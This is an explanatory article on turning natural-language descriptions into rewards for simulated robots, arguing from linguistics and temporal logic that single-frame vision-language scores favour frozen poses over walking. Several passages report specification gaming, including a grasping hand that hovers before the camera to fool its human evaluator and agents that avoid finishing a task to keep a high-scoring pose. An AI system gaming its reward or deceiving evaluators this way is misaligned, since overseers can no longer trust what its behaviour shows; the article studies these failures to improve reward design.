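# Specifying goals in natural language for control agents: why a fixed pose is easier to score than continuous behaviour

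## How a sentence becomes a reward

Natural-language goal specification means using a sentence, such as "a person kneeling", instead of an engineer's formula to tell a control agent what to do. A control agent is a program that moves a simulated or real body by setting the forces at its joints. A separate model, trained on captioned pictures to relate images to words, scores how well the agent's behaviour matches the sentence. The agent then learns to raise that score by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. So far this has mostly worked better for goals that one picture can illustrate, such as kneeling or doing the splits, than for walking or juggling, where reaching a single pose isn't enough to succeed.

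### The humanoid and its reward

The definitions here follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory guide to the field. At every step the agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment changes. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. An observation is whatever part of the state the agent can access. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number.

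The example here is a simulated robot described in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments. The robot has a torso, arms and two legs. An action is a list of 17 torques between −0.4 and 0.4, one for each motorised joint. A step lasts 0.015 seconds, and an episode (one attempt) runs for up to 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds.

The environment comes with a hand-written reward for walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. At each step the robot gets 5 points if its torso is between 1 and 2 metres off the ground, plus 1.25 points for every metre per second of forward speed, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. Before penalties, a robot standing still gets 5 points a step, and one walking at one metre per second gets 6.25, four fifths of which is for staying upright. The torque penalty is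 at most about 0.27 points (0.1 × 17 × 0.4²), so walking still scores higher than standing.

Training does not maximise the reward of any one step. It maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of this humanoid for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps, with γ = 0.95. With this discount, a reward 14 steps away counts for slightly less than half as much as an immediate one. If their steps had the default length, 14 steps is about a fifth of a second. A constant reward of 1 over the whole episode gives a return of about 19.9, compared with 100 without discounting. A policy can therefore increase its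 return by passing through some low-reward states to reach a high-reward pose, but only if the high rewards arrive fairly soon or last a long time.

### State, configuration and frame

The simulator stores the humanoid's positions and velocities in separate lists. The robot's configuration, q, consists of 24 position values: three for the torso's location, four for its orientation, and one for the angle of each of the 17 joints. Another 23 values, v, give the velocities of the same parts. The state is the pair (q, v).

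A frame is a single rendered image of the robot from one camera. Rocamonde and colleagues write it as a function of the state, ψ(s). If the simulator renders frames without motion blur, ψ(q, v) depends only on the positions q, not on the velocities v. A humanoid in mid-stride, with its right leg forward and left heel off the ground, could be moving forward at one metre per second, toppling backward, or momentarily still between two movements, and the frame would be the same. A single-frame reward, which depends only on the current frame, therefore cannot distinguish these cases. The hand-written walking reward can, because it uses the distance the body moves between time steps.

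An image also leaves out some of the configuration. An arm behind the torso is invisible from the front, and the standard camera in this environment travels with the robot, so the figure stays in the middle of the picture however far it has gone. In *RLZero*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) matched images from a generated video to images of their own agent. A single image carries too little information about velocity and acceleration, so they matched short stacks of frames, usually the current one and the three before it.

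A designer can still give the policy the full state, including velocities, and compute only the reward from images. The agent then receives its own speed as an input, but its reward does not depend on that speed.

### Why use words at all

The walking reward looks simple partly because somebody has already found weights that work. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also watched 30 experts write rewards for a toy problem on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again. Even on this problem, 53% of the experts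 wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to score each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. Suppose a designer rewards the agent at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for any state in which it has just eaten. The best policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking until time runs out, even though the reward looks reasonable because not being thirsty is a useful step toward eating. The difference between scoring moments and summing the scores is also important for rewards that come from pictures, since each picture shows only one moment.

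Learning algorithms are also good at finding behaviour that earns reward but that the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 cases of agents that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead. A boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones. A simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk exploited a physics bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

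More recent benchmarks have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) checks the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The only two raters were co-authors, so their ratings alone are weak evidence. But the researchers also scripted two policies, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the learned ones. That result doesn't depend on the raters' judgment or on a quirk of the training.

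One can instead ask people to rate the behaviour and train a model to predict their ratings. Rocamonde and colleagues object that this is expensive, and a rough calculation supports them. A person who judged one frame per second, without sleeping, would need about 116 days to rate the 10 million steps of one of their humanoid runs. In practice people rate a sample and the model predicts the rest, but a new task generally requires new ratings. Raters can also be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera. From that single angle, it looked to the human evaluator as if it had succeeded.

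Writing a sentence is easy by comparison and takes no training in reward design. The idea of instructing agents in words is much older than the current methods, but Sikchi and colleagues explain that the need to collect examples of behaviour in each new environment and label them with descriptions held it back. Models trained on captioned images from the internet make it possible to skip that step. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the humanoid experiments, adds that the arrangement is interesting as a small, observable case of one trained model overseeing another, which researchers had until then studied mostly with text alone.

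### Images and text in one space

A vision-language model is trained on images or videos together with text. Here it is used to score how well an image fits a sentence. The most important one for this subject is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. Both networks produce lists of the same length, so the arrows for an image and a sentence lie in the same space, and the angle between them can be measured.

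The training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns from wrong pairings as well as right ones. A batch of four images and their four captions has sixteen possible image-caption pairs, four of them correct. Training adjusts both networks so that the two arrows in each correct pair point in more similar directions and the two arrows in each of the twelve wrong pairs point in less similar ones. Nobody gives the model a definition of kneeling, but pictures of kneeling people end up close to captions that mention kneeling because that arrangement makes it easier to tell right pairs from wrong ones.

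The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

Multiplying each entry of u by the matching entry of w and adding up the products gives u · w. ‖u‖ and ‖w‖ are the lengths of u and w. Dividing u · w by both lengths gives 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two, with invented values. Suppose the text network turns "a humanoid robot kneeling" into (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. The image network turns a frame of the robot kneeling into (4, 3), also of length 5, and a frame of the robot standing into (1, 0), of length 1.

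- Kneeling frame: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Standing frame: (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 1) = 3/5 = 0.60

Had the kneeling frame come out as (8, 6), twice as long, its similarity would still be 0.96, because only direction counts.

A number of this kind is an image-text score, and the simplest way to turn a sentence into a reward is to pay the agent that score at every step. If l is the sentence, the reward is

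R(s) = cos(text embedding of l, image embedding of ψ(s))

The computer needs to encode the sentence only once. During training it renders the states that the agent passes through, encodes the frames in large batches, and passes the scores to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses them as it would use scores from a hand-written formula. With the invented numbers above and γ = 0.95, a robot that kneels for all 100 steps of an episode gets a return of about 19.1, while one that stands throughout gets about 11.9, so training would favour kneeling.

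What the agent learns depends on the differences between frames' scores, and the absolute size of the scores hardly matters. Adding 10 to every reward in a fixed-length episode would raise every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the best. With a real model, the differences between frames are usually far smaller than the 0.36 in the example.

Rewards are only one use of these models in reinforcement learning. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, also lists checking whether an attempt succeeded and giving the agent a more useful representation of its state.

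A video-language model works the same way but encodes several frames, often eight, into a single embedding in the same space as text. The similarity between that embedding and the sentence's embedding serves as a clip reward. Because the model receives the frames in order, a forward stride can have a different embedding from the same frames reversed, whereas the average of eight separate image-text scores would be identical for both. Eight consecutive frames of the humanoid cover only about a tenth of a second, so a clip has to skip most frames to contain a whole stride.

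### Four routes from text to behaviour

Researchers use a sentence to train an agent in four main ways. The most direct is to score each frame against the sentence, as in the kneeling example. The second is to use the sentence to choose a target frame, one image or configuration that stands for the whole task, and train the agent to reach it. The third works with motion, and either gives a clip reward or produces a target motion for the agent to imitate. RLZero, for example, generates a short video from the sentence and derives a policy that passes through similar states. The fourth replaces similarity scores with either a program, written by a language model, that computes the reward from physical quantities such as forward speed, or a vision-language model that rates an attempt from its frames.

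## Poses, outcomes and activities: what kind of thing a description names

Training an agent to reach a target frame works only if a single frame can represent the task, as it can for "a person kneeling" but not for "a person walking". In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog from short descriptions. They handled walking separately because it has "no canonical pose or goal frame" that would count as success once reached. In *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) built an agent that picks a configuration to fit the sentence and then moves into it. Their approach rules out tasks "with no natural final configuration, such as juggling or cycling".

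Both descriptions fit walking, but they don't quite identify the problem. A backflip has a natural final configuration, standing on two feet, but a picture of it is useless as a goal because the robot was already standing that way before it started. "Never touch the wall" has no final configuration, yet a designer can check it quite well one picture at a time.

### Canonical goal states

A canonical goal state is a state, or a set of states that look alike, that counts as success at a task. If G is that set, the agent is succeeding exactly when its current state is in G, however it got there. The frames of the states in G must resemble one another and differ from the frames of other states, because otherwise no picture could represent the whole set. A kneeling humanoid can turn its head or move an arm a little and still be in G. "Be somewhere other than where you started" also has a set of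 successful states, but they don't look alike. A pose task is a task with a canonical goal state that one frame can show.

Luo and colleagues also mention that single images don't show speed, which can be a problem even when a goal frame exists. For example, "close the door quickly" has an obvious goal frame, a closed door, but a picture of it doesn't show how fast the door closed.

Their account is a little loose in describing image scorers such as CLIP as methods that select a goal frame for the agent to reach. CLIP itself only scores each frame. The highest-scoring frame that the agent can reach and hold then tends to become the goal by default, whether or not the task has one.

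### What kinds of verbs there are

Philosophers and linguists drew the relevant distinctions long before anyone trained a robot from a sentence. In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted English verbs by the way the things they describe occupy time. Filip (2021), in *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*, surveys the field that grew out of this work and sets out Vendler's four classes:

- States, such as knowing or loving, hold at every instant of the period for which they last.
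- Activities, such as running or pushing a cart, go on for a time and have no set finish.
- Accomplishments, such as running a mile or drawing a circle, also take time, but they proceed toward an end point that is essential to them.
- Achievements, such as reaching a summit or winning a race, occur at a single moment.

Ordinary phrases show the differences, since people run *for* half an hour but run a mile *in* ten minutes. *Tense, Aspect, and Event Structure*, the introduction to a collection of papers on time in language, describes another of Vendler's tests: someone who stops running did run, but someone who stops running a mile didn't run a mile. The test also applies to agents, because a training episode ends after a fixed number of steps whatever the agent is doing. A humanoid that is running when the episode ends has still run, but one that is on its way to a door hasn't walked to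 the door.

The verb alone doesn't determine the class. *The Effects of Aspectual Class on the Temporal Structure of Discourse* (Dowty, 1986) uses the example "John was walking to the station". "Walk" is an activity, "walk to the station" is an accomplishment, and the whole sentence describes a state, for a reason discussed below.

Dowty also gives exact definitions, which test a sentence against stretches of time. Suppose that a sentence is true of some interval.

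- If it describes a state, it must also be true of every shorter interval inside that one. If John was asleep from one until two, he was asleep in every part of that hour.
- If it describes an activity, it must be true of the shorter intervals inside "down to a certain limit in size". If John walked from one until two, he walked during most parts of the hour, but not during every thousandth of a second.
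- If it describes an accomplishment or an achievement, it must be false of every shorter interval inside. If John took exactly from 1 September to 1 June to build a house, he did not build a house between September and Christmas.

Dowty groups accomplishments and achievements together because they are hard to distinguish. Dying, for example, is supposed to happen at a moment, but a physician may see it as a process with several stages.

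The "limit in size" is the important part for walking. Vendler thought that in an activity "any part of the process is of the same nature as the whole". Linguists now reject this. *Stratified reference* (Champollion, 2015) repeats the standard counterexample, which is waltzing. A waltz takes at least three steps, so two people who waltzed for an hour did not waltz at each instant of it. Filip makes the same point with a frozen video frame of a person with one foot raised. A viewer can't tell whether the person is walking, running, strolling or just lifting a foot.

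There is no general rule for how long the smallest part of an activity is. Filip says it depends on the activity and the context, and Champollion reports that linguists haven't agreed on how to build this minimum length into a definition. For the humanoid, one full stride (a step with each foot) is a reasonable choice for the smallest part of walking. If a stride lasts about a second, it spans about 67 simulator frames.

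Even the smallest part of kneeling seems to take more than a single frame. Filip describes Dowty's example of a film frame that shows a book on a table. The frame establishes that the book is on the table, but not that it is *lying* there, because it might be sliding across the table and about to fall off. Dowty concluded that sitting, standing and lying require information about at least two moments, even though nothing changes between them. Kneeling seems to belong in the same group, since a frame of the humanoid on its knees could show it settled there or falling forward.

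Pose tasks avoid this problem because a designer can check them one frame at a time. If every frame shows the same kneeling pose, the robot must have knelt and stayed there, since movement would change the picture. Walking can't be checked this way, because any set of acceptable frames that covers a whole stride also accepts a robot frozen at one point in the stride. A single-frame reward can therefore end up favouring standing still.

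### Three logical forms

Linear temporal logic is a notation for stating how a system should behave over time. Let p and q be conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the door". The symbol ◇ means "at this step or some later one", □ means "at this step and every later one", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Three forms cover most of the tasks here.

An **achievement goal** has the form ◇p ("eventually p"), which means the agent has to bring p about at least once. The term is broader than Vendler's "achievement" because it also covers accomplishments such as walking to the station.

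A **maintenance goal** is □p, or "always p". The agent has to keep p true throughout.

A **recurring goal** has the form □◇p ∧ □◇q, or "p again and again, and q again and again". ◇p means p is true now or at some later step. The □ in front requires this at every step, so the agent can never be finished with p. The same applies to q.

For walking, p could be "the right foot is on the ground in front of the left" and q could be "the left foot is on the ground in front of the right". The two can't be true together, so the robot has to keep moving from one to the other, and a robot that stops in either pose fails. A robot told to kneel succeeds by stopping in the right pose.

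The formula describes behaviour that never ends, so it must be changed before it applies to a real training run. At the last step of an episode, no steps remain, so □◇p and □◇q together require p and q to be true at that same step, and no robot can hold both poses at once. The usual remedy is a deadline. For example, at every step with at least 67 steps left in the episode, each pose must occur within the next 67 steps.

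Even with a deadline, alternating between two poses is necessary for walking but not sufficient. A robot that jumps on the spot and swaps its feet satisfies the formula. So does one that walks backwards, because the sequence p, q, p, q is the same in both directions. Adding the two poses in which one foot swings past the other would reveal the direction, since walking forwards goes through the four poses in the opposite order from walking backwards.

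The formula for kneeling also needs a small change. Dowty observes that verbs such as "sit" and "stand" can describe either being in a position or getting into it, and "kneel" works the same way. A humanoid that starts upright can't satisfy □p, because p is false at the first step. The designer wants ◇□p, meaning that the robot gets onto its knees at some point and then stays there.

The logical form of an accomplishment can leave out part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* analyses crossing the street as the start of a crossing activity, its continuation, and a resulting state. The formula ◇p ("eventually p") keeps only the resulting state. If "walk to the door" is written as "eventually at the door", a humanoid can satisfy it by crawling there.

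### Whether the task has an end, and whether a picture shows it

For any description, it helps to ask whether the task has an end state the agent must reach, and whether you can tell success from failure from a picture of that state. If the task has no end state, you can still ask whether pictures taken along the way would be enough to tell.

| Task | Logical form | Does it have an end? | Do pictures distinguish success from failure? |
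|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, from a standing start | ◇□p, where p is "on its knees" | Yes, the kneeling pose, which the robot then holds | Yes, if the pose stays the same from frame to frame |
| Standing still | □p, where p is "in the starting pose" | No | Yes, if the pose stays the same from frame to frame |
| Balancing on one leg | □p, where p is "upright with one foot raised" | No | Partly: a frame shows a fall, but not always the loss of balance before it |
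| Walking to a door | ◇p, where p is "at the door" | Yes, being at the door | Yes for arriving, no for walking |
| Backflip | ◇(p ∧ ◇q), where p is "upside down in the air" and q is "on its feet" | Yes, the landing | No: the landing looks like the start |
| Running | □◇p ∧ □◇q, where p and q are opposite leg positions | No | No |
| "Never touch the wall" | □¬p, where p is "touching the wall" | No | One frame can prove failure, but proving success takes all of them |

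The formula for the backflip requires the robot to be upside down in the air at some step and to land on its feet at a later one. Filip discusses verbs with a similar structure, including "blink", "knock" and "flash", which linguists call semelfactives. A blink begins and ends with the eye open. A backflip takes longer, but it also returns to its starting state, so its final frame contains no evidence that anything happened.

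A designer could instead pick a frame from the middle of the backflip, when the robot is upside down in the air. That frame at least differs from one of the robot standing, but it would fit a front flip equally well, or a robot about to land on its head. The robot also can't hold that pose, so it can't use the strategy that works for kneeling.

Standing still and balancing look similar in the table, but only standing still fixes the robot's pose. A robot balancing on one leg can, and sometimes must, swing its arms and shift its hips to stay upright. Many different frames are therefore compatible with success, and a single frame of the robot leaning doesn't show whether the lean is getting worse. A reward based on images could still penalise a fall when it happened.

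Running is difficult on both counts. In each running stride, both feet are briefly off the ground, and a frame of that moment rules out walking but not jumping. Luo and colleagues point out that a hand-written reward may also use different speed thresholds for walking and running, and an agent that learns only from pictures has no access to the speed sensor or to either threshold.

The instruction not to touch the wall is the most useful case for separating the two questions. Dowty shows that the negation of any simple sentence describes a state, so "the robot is not touching the wall" can be true at every moment, just as "the robot is asleep" can. But the successful states don't look alike, since the robot might be kneeling, running or lying on its back. The task therefore has no canonical goal state, and any target frame would specify far more than the instruction does. Checking frames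 one by one still works, provided the camera can see the point of contact and the robot doesn't brush the wall between frames. Standing still would be a correct solution here.

Walking is hard to specify with pictures because success depends on a change from one frame to the next, as it does in running and in a backflip. The lack of an end doesn't explain the difficulty, since standing still has no end either and a picture can specify it. "No natural final configuration" is a good description of juggling and cycling, which Cachet and colleagues' method can't handle, but the method would have just as much trouble with a backflip, which does have an end.

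### Is steady walking a state?

A good objection to treating walking as different in kind from standing is that a humanoid walking steadily at one metre per second is upright and moving forward at every time step. Once the description includes velocity, walking looks like a maintenance goal, □p. The hand-written walking reward scores it in much this way, by height and forward speed at each time step.

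English grammar seems to support the objection. On Dowty's simplified definition, "John is walking" is true of an interval I if some longer interval I′ contains I and "John walks" is true of I′. Any part of I, however short, also lies inside I′, so "John is walking" is true of that part too. Because this holds for every part, the sentence describes a state. The same reasoning applies to any verb in the "-ing" form, which is why "John was walking to the station" counted as a state. Luo and colleagues used both "a person kneeling" and "a person walking" as descriptions, and a designer can't tell from their grammar that one will be harder than the other.

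But under the definition, whether "John is walking" is true at an instant depends on I′, which extends beyond that instant. John counts as walking now because of the steps he takes before and after. The sentence can therefore describe a state that a picture of that instant doesn't show.

The physical version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because walking can be tested at each moment if the test can use velocities. Apart from the distance travelled, a perfectly regular gait repeats the same loop of positions and velocities with each stride. Staying on that loop is a maintenance goal, and a robot can't satisfy it by freezing, because every state on the loop includes a forward velocity that carries the robot to the next state.

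A picture can't provide that test because it doesn't show velocities. Without them, C is a loop of poses, and a robot could be motionless in any of them. The states on C also look different from one another, so C isn't a canonical goal state, even though staying on it amounts to walking.

Velocity helps identify some activities more than others. Filip reports a distinction that the philosopher Barry Taylor drew between activities like falling and activities like walking or chuckling. Even a microsecond of a fall plausibly counts as falling, so the position and velocity at that moment are almost enough to identify it. Walking has to be judged over a stride or more, because someone who takes a single step and then stops passes through much the same positions and velocities as someone in the middle of a long walk. Forward speed alone is an even weaker test, since the simulated robot that hooked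 its legs together and slid along the ground was also moving forward.

Two successive frames would be enough to estimate a rough velocity, at least for the parts of the body the camera can see. Dividing the change in a joint's angle by the 0.015 seconds between frames gives its turning speed. Recognising a gait takes about a stride, or some 67 frames.

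## Why a single-frame reward can favour standing still

Suppose the humanoid's only reward is the image-text score for "a person walking". A robot that freezes in mid-stride can then earn more than one that walks, given three premises:

1. The reward at each step is f(x), where x is the current frame and f is the scoring model.
2. Of all the frames the robot can reach, one has the highest score, and the robot can hold the pose in it.
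3. Walking takes the robot through frames with lower scores.

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this fault in a humanoid that should be learning to run. Scores from single images reward the robot for being in the highest-scoring states, so it keeps returning to the pose that looks most like running instead of alternating its legs. They conclude that agents can't learn rhythmic movements from such scores. Their reasoning supports the slightly weaker claim that a rhythmic movement such as walking isn't the best policy under these scores. Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy, so a robot might still end up walking, but only because training fell short of it.

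### Holding the best frame

Call the highest score f\*. A robot that starts in the best pose and holds it indefinitely gets a return of

f\* + γf\* + γ²f\* + … = f\* / (1 − γ)

A robot that starts in the same pose and walks gets f\* at some steps and less at others. No term in its sum is larger than the matching term above, and some are smaller, so its return is lower for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

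For example, take a gait with four phases, each lasting one step. The frames score 0.30 with the right foot forward, 0.27 as the left leg swings past, 0.24 with the left foot forward, and 0.27 as the right leg swings past. (The values are invented.) With γ = 0.99, walking returns

(0.30 + 0.99 × 0.27 + 0.99² × 0.24 + 0.99³ × 0.27) / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 27.0

while holding the first pose returns 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. A stride of four steps is far too quick for the humanoid, but a realistic length changes little. If each phase lasts 17 steps, so that a stride takes about a second, walking returns 27.3.

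The size of the discount factor starts to matter when the robot begins somewhere else and has to get into the best pose first. Suppose this takes T steps, during which it earns d less per step than it would by walking, and that afterwards it earns g more per step. Freezing is then better if

γᵀg > (1 − γᵀ)d

If d and g are both 0.03 and γ = 0.99, getting into position is worthwhile only if it takes the robot at most 68 steps, or about a second. With γ = 0.95, the value in Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid experiments, the limit is 13 steps. If the frames along the way score zero, so that d is 0.27, the limit at γ = 0.99 falls to 10 steps. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches g and the right side approaches zero, so any finite delay becomes worthwhile.

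A better vision-language model wouldn't solve this. Whatever f is, the average score over a stride can't exceed the score of the best frame in that stride. If the robot can hold every pose in its gait, no single-frame reward can make walking strictly better than every way of standing still. A designer can at most achieve a tie, by making every frame of the stride score the same. Even a small torque penalty would then break the tie, probably in favour of freezing, since walking usually takes more effort.

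Luo, Zhang and colleagues cite *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for the fault, but that paper is mostly about a different problem, inaccurate scores. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learning to open a door from image scores moved toward where its gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle, and got stuck. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the images the scoring model was trained on and the simulated scenes. A more accurate model could fix that failure, because an open door looks different from a closed one.

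### Frames in any order

A single-frame reward has a second fault, which remains even if every phase of the gait scores the same. Without discounting, the return is the sum f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N), which doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Reversing a clip of the humanoid walking forwards makes it appear to walk backwards but doesn't change the return. A real robot walking backwards wouldn't retrace its forward gait exactly, because its feet would hit the ground differently, but the reward wouldn't discourage it from coming close.

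The total reward also barely depends on the robot's speed. A robot that completes twice as many strides in an episode spends half as long in each phase of each stride, so it spends the same share of the episode in each pose. Its total reward is therefore the same, apart from small differences in which moments the frames capture. A robot that took one very slow stride over a 15-second episode would earn about as much as one that took 15.

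Discounting gives earlier frames more weight, so the order of frames has a small effect on the return, but not a useful one. Suppose the four phases score 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.26 in forward order. Walking forwards from the first phase returns about 0.01 more than walking backwards, out of a total of about 27, but from the third phase, walking backwards returns more by the same amount.

### Poses the robot can't hold

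The second premise is the easiest to question. The frame that looks most like running may be one with both feet off the ground, and no robot can stay in the air. Flight can even be part of a gait's definition. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) specifies a minimum share of time with no foot touching the ground for bounding, a fast gait of four-legged robots.

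In such cases, freezing scores higher than running if the best pose the robot can hold scores above the gait's average. Suppose a running humanoid spends 30% of its time in flight, where frames score 0.30, and its other frames average 0.26. Its overall average is 0.272, so it would score higher by freezing in a pose that scores 0.28, but not if the best pose it can hold scores 0.27.

This reward would rule out standing still, but it wouldn't make running the best policy. A robot that hopped on the spot, striking a running pose each time it left the ground, could spend just as much time in the air.

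The premise is more plausible for walking. Both feet are on the ground for part of each stride, and a robot can usually balance in that position. A pose that leans well forward is harder to hold, because the robot would fall unless it took another step. If frames showing that lean scored much higher than upright ones, the robot might have to keep stepping to get the higher score.

The choice of camera also matters. The humanoid's standard camera moves with it, but a fixed camera would show where the humanoid is in the scene. If the score were highest with the humanoid in the middle of the picture, it would walk there and stop. It would keep walking only if the score kept rising with distance. There is little reason to expect that, since someone walking at one end of a road fits "a person walking" as well as someone walking at the other end.

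A designer could instead show velocity in the frame by rendering motion blur or drawing a speedometer in the corner. All three premises could then be true without favouring standing still, because the robot could keep producing the highest-scoring frame only by continuing to move. But the scoring model would have to connect the blur or the speedometer with the word "walking".

### Adding the score to a task reward

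The argument so far assumes that the image score is the whole reward. Designers often add it to a reward that already describes the task, which Fu and colleagues write as

r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM

Here r_VLM is the image-text score and ρ is its weight. Freezing is now better only if ρ times the gap in image scores exceeds the gap in task reward. Under the hand-written humanoid reward, walking at one metre per second earns 1.25 points more per step than standing, before penalties. If the gap in image scores is 0.03, ρ would have to be above about 42 for freezing to be better. A smaller weight could still change the gait, for instance by making it worthwhile to linger in high-scoring poses.

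The balance is different if the task reward is sparse, meaning the agent gets 1 point for success and nothing otherwise. Suppose success ends the episode, γ is 0.99, and a robot arm can hold a pose just short of success that scores 0.30. Finishing is worth about 1 point and holding the pose is worth 30ρ, so if the weight ρ is above about 0.033, the best policy is never to finish. *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning* (Lundgren, 2025) gives the standard setting for FuRL as 0.05, which is above that threshold. Luo, Zhang and colleagues warn of the same problem in their conference slides, where an agent avoids completing a task so that it can stay in a visually appealing pose. If episodes had a fixed length and every step after success earned another point, finishing would be the better choice.

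Luo, Zhang and colleagues also found that adding image scores to a reward for running cut the average return from about 648 to about 15. A drop that large could come from the robot getting stuck early in training or from a change in the best policy.

A safer approach is to reward changes in the score. If Φ(s) is the image score in state s, the extra reward at each step is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does. If the bonus were the only reward, every policy would get the same return, so it can't specify a task by itself.

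### Velocity, windows and one bit of memory

A reward on the current state can favour walking if it gives points for speed, as the hand-written humanoid reward does. But hand-written rewards can also favour standing still. The hand-written reward for a four-legged robot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) gives points for keeping the feet on targets they have already hit, and penalises slipping and jerky movement. A robot that never moves does well on all three, so the designers added a term to prevent this.

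The simplest way to add history to a reward is to include a second frame. Lundgren trained robot arms with a reward based on the difference between the embeddings of the current frame and an earlier one. Across six manipulation tasks, this improved a measure of learning efficiency by 23.0% over earlier methods. Rewards that used only fixed extra information, such as the first frame of the episode, improved it by 18.4%, and combining the two kinds improved it by 25.4%. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on tracking recent movement. The results are also only weak evidence about gaits, because tasks like opening a door or a drawer have an end state that a picture can show.

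Rewarding a gait may require a record of more than a few recent frames. In *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, DeFazio and Zhang (2021) taught a simulated four-legged robot to trot, which means lifting one diagonal pair of feet and then the other. When all four feet are on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on which pair it lifted last, and the most recent frames may not show that.

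They solved this with a reward machine, an idea that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a small number of internal states, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into an ordinary one. The machine for trotting has two states:

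- It moves from state 0 to state 1, and pays a bonus, when only the front-left and back-right feet are in the air.
- It moves from state 1 back to state 0, and pays another bonus, when only the front-right and back-left feet are in the air.
- At every other step it stays in the same state and pays an ordinary walking reward, which is the distance moved forward in that step minus an energy cost.

A robot that lifts one pair of feet and freezes gets the bonus only once. To get it again, it has to lift the other pair. This is the recurring goal □◇p ∧ □◇q from temporal logic, and tracking it takes one bit of memory. Two image-text scores, one for each pose, could replace the foot sensors if the vision-language model could reliably distinguish the left legs from the right.

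A robot could collect a fixed bonus for switching feet by marching on the spot. DeFazio and Zhang instead set the bonus to 10,000 × tanh(Δx), where Δx is the distance in metres that the robot moves forward during the step. The value of tanh(Δx) is close to Δx for small distances and never exceeds 1. Marching on the spot therefore earns no bonus, and switching feet while moving backwards loses points.

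In theory, the reward still has a narrower loophole. A robot earns about 200 points for moving 2 centimetres forward on a step when it switches feet, but loses only 0.02 points, plus a penalty for the energy used, for moving 2 centimetres back on any other step. A robot that lurched forward at each switch and slid back in between would collect nearly the full bonus without making any net progress.

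DeFazio and Zhang compared agents that received different information, training each type five times on each of three gaits, for five million steps per run. Agents that observed the machine's internal state switched between the required poses more often than agents that instead observed the last three time steps, which cover an eighth of a second at 24 decisions per second. A third group observed the current foot contacts and matched the first group only on pacing, a gait in which the two legs on the same side move together. All three groups had equivalent rewards, so the difference came from what they could observe. The first group followed the gait more closely but covered somewhat less distance, and DeFazio and Zhang describe a trade-off between following the gait and walking fast.

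A reward can use a clock instead of a memory of past events. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020), each foot of a two-legged robot repeats a cycle with a swing phase, when the reward penalises force on the foot, and a stance phase, when it penalises the foot's speed. Shifting one foot's cycle relative to the other's produces different gaits. A robot that stood still would lose reward whenever a foot was due to be in the air, but marching on the spot would satisfy these terms. *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same approach, with separate reward terms for moving forwards, backwards or sideways.

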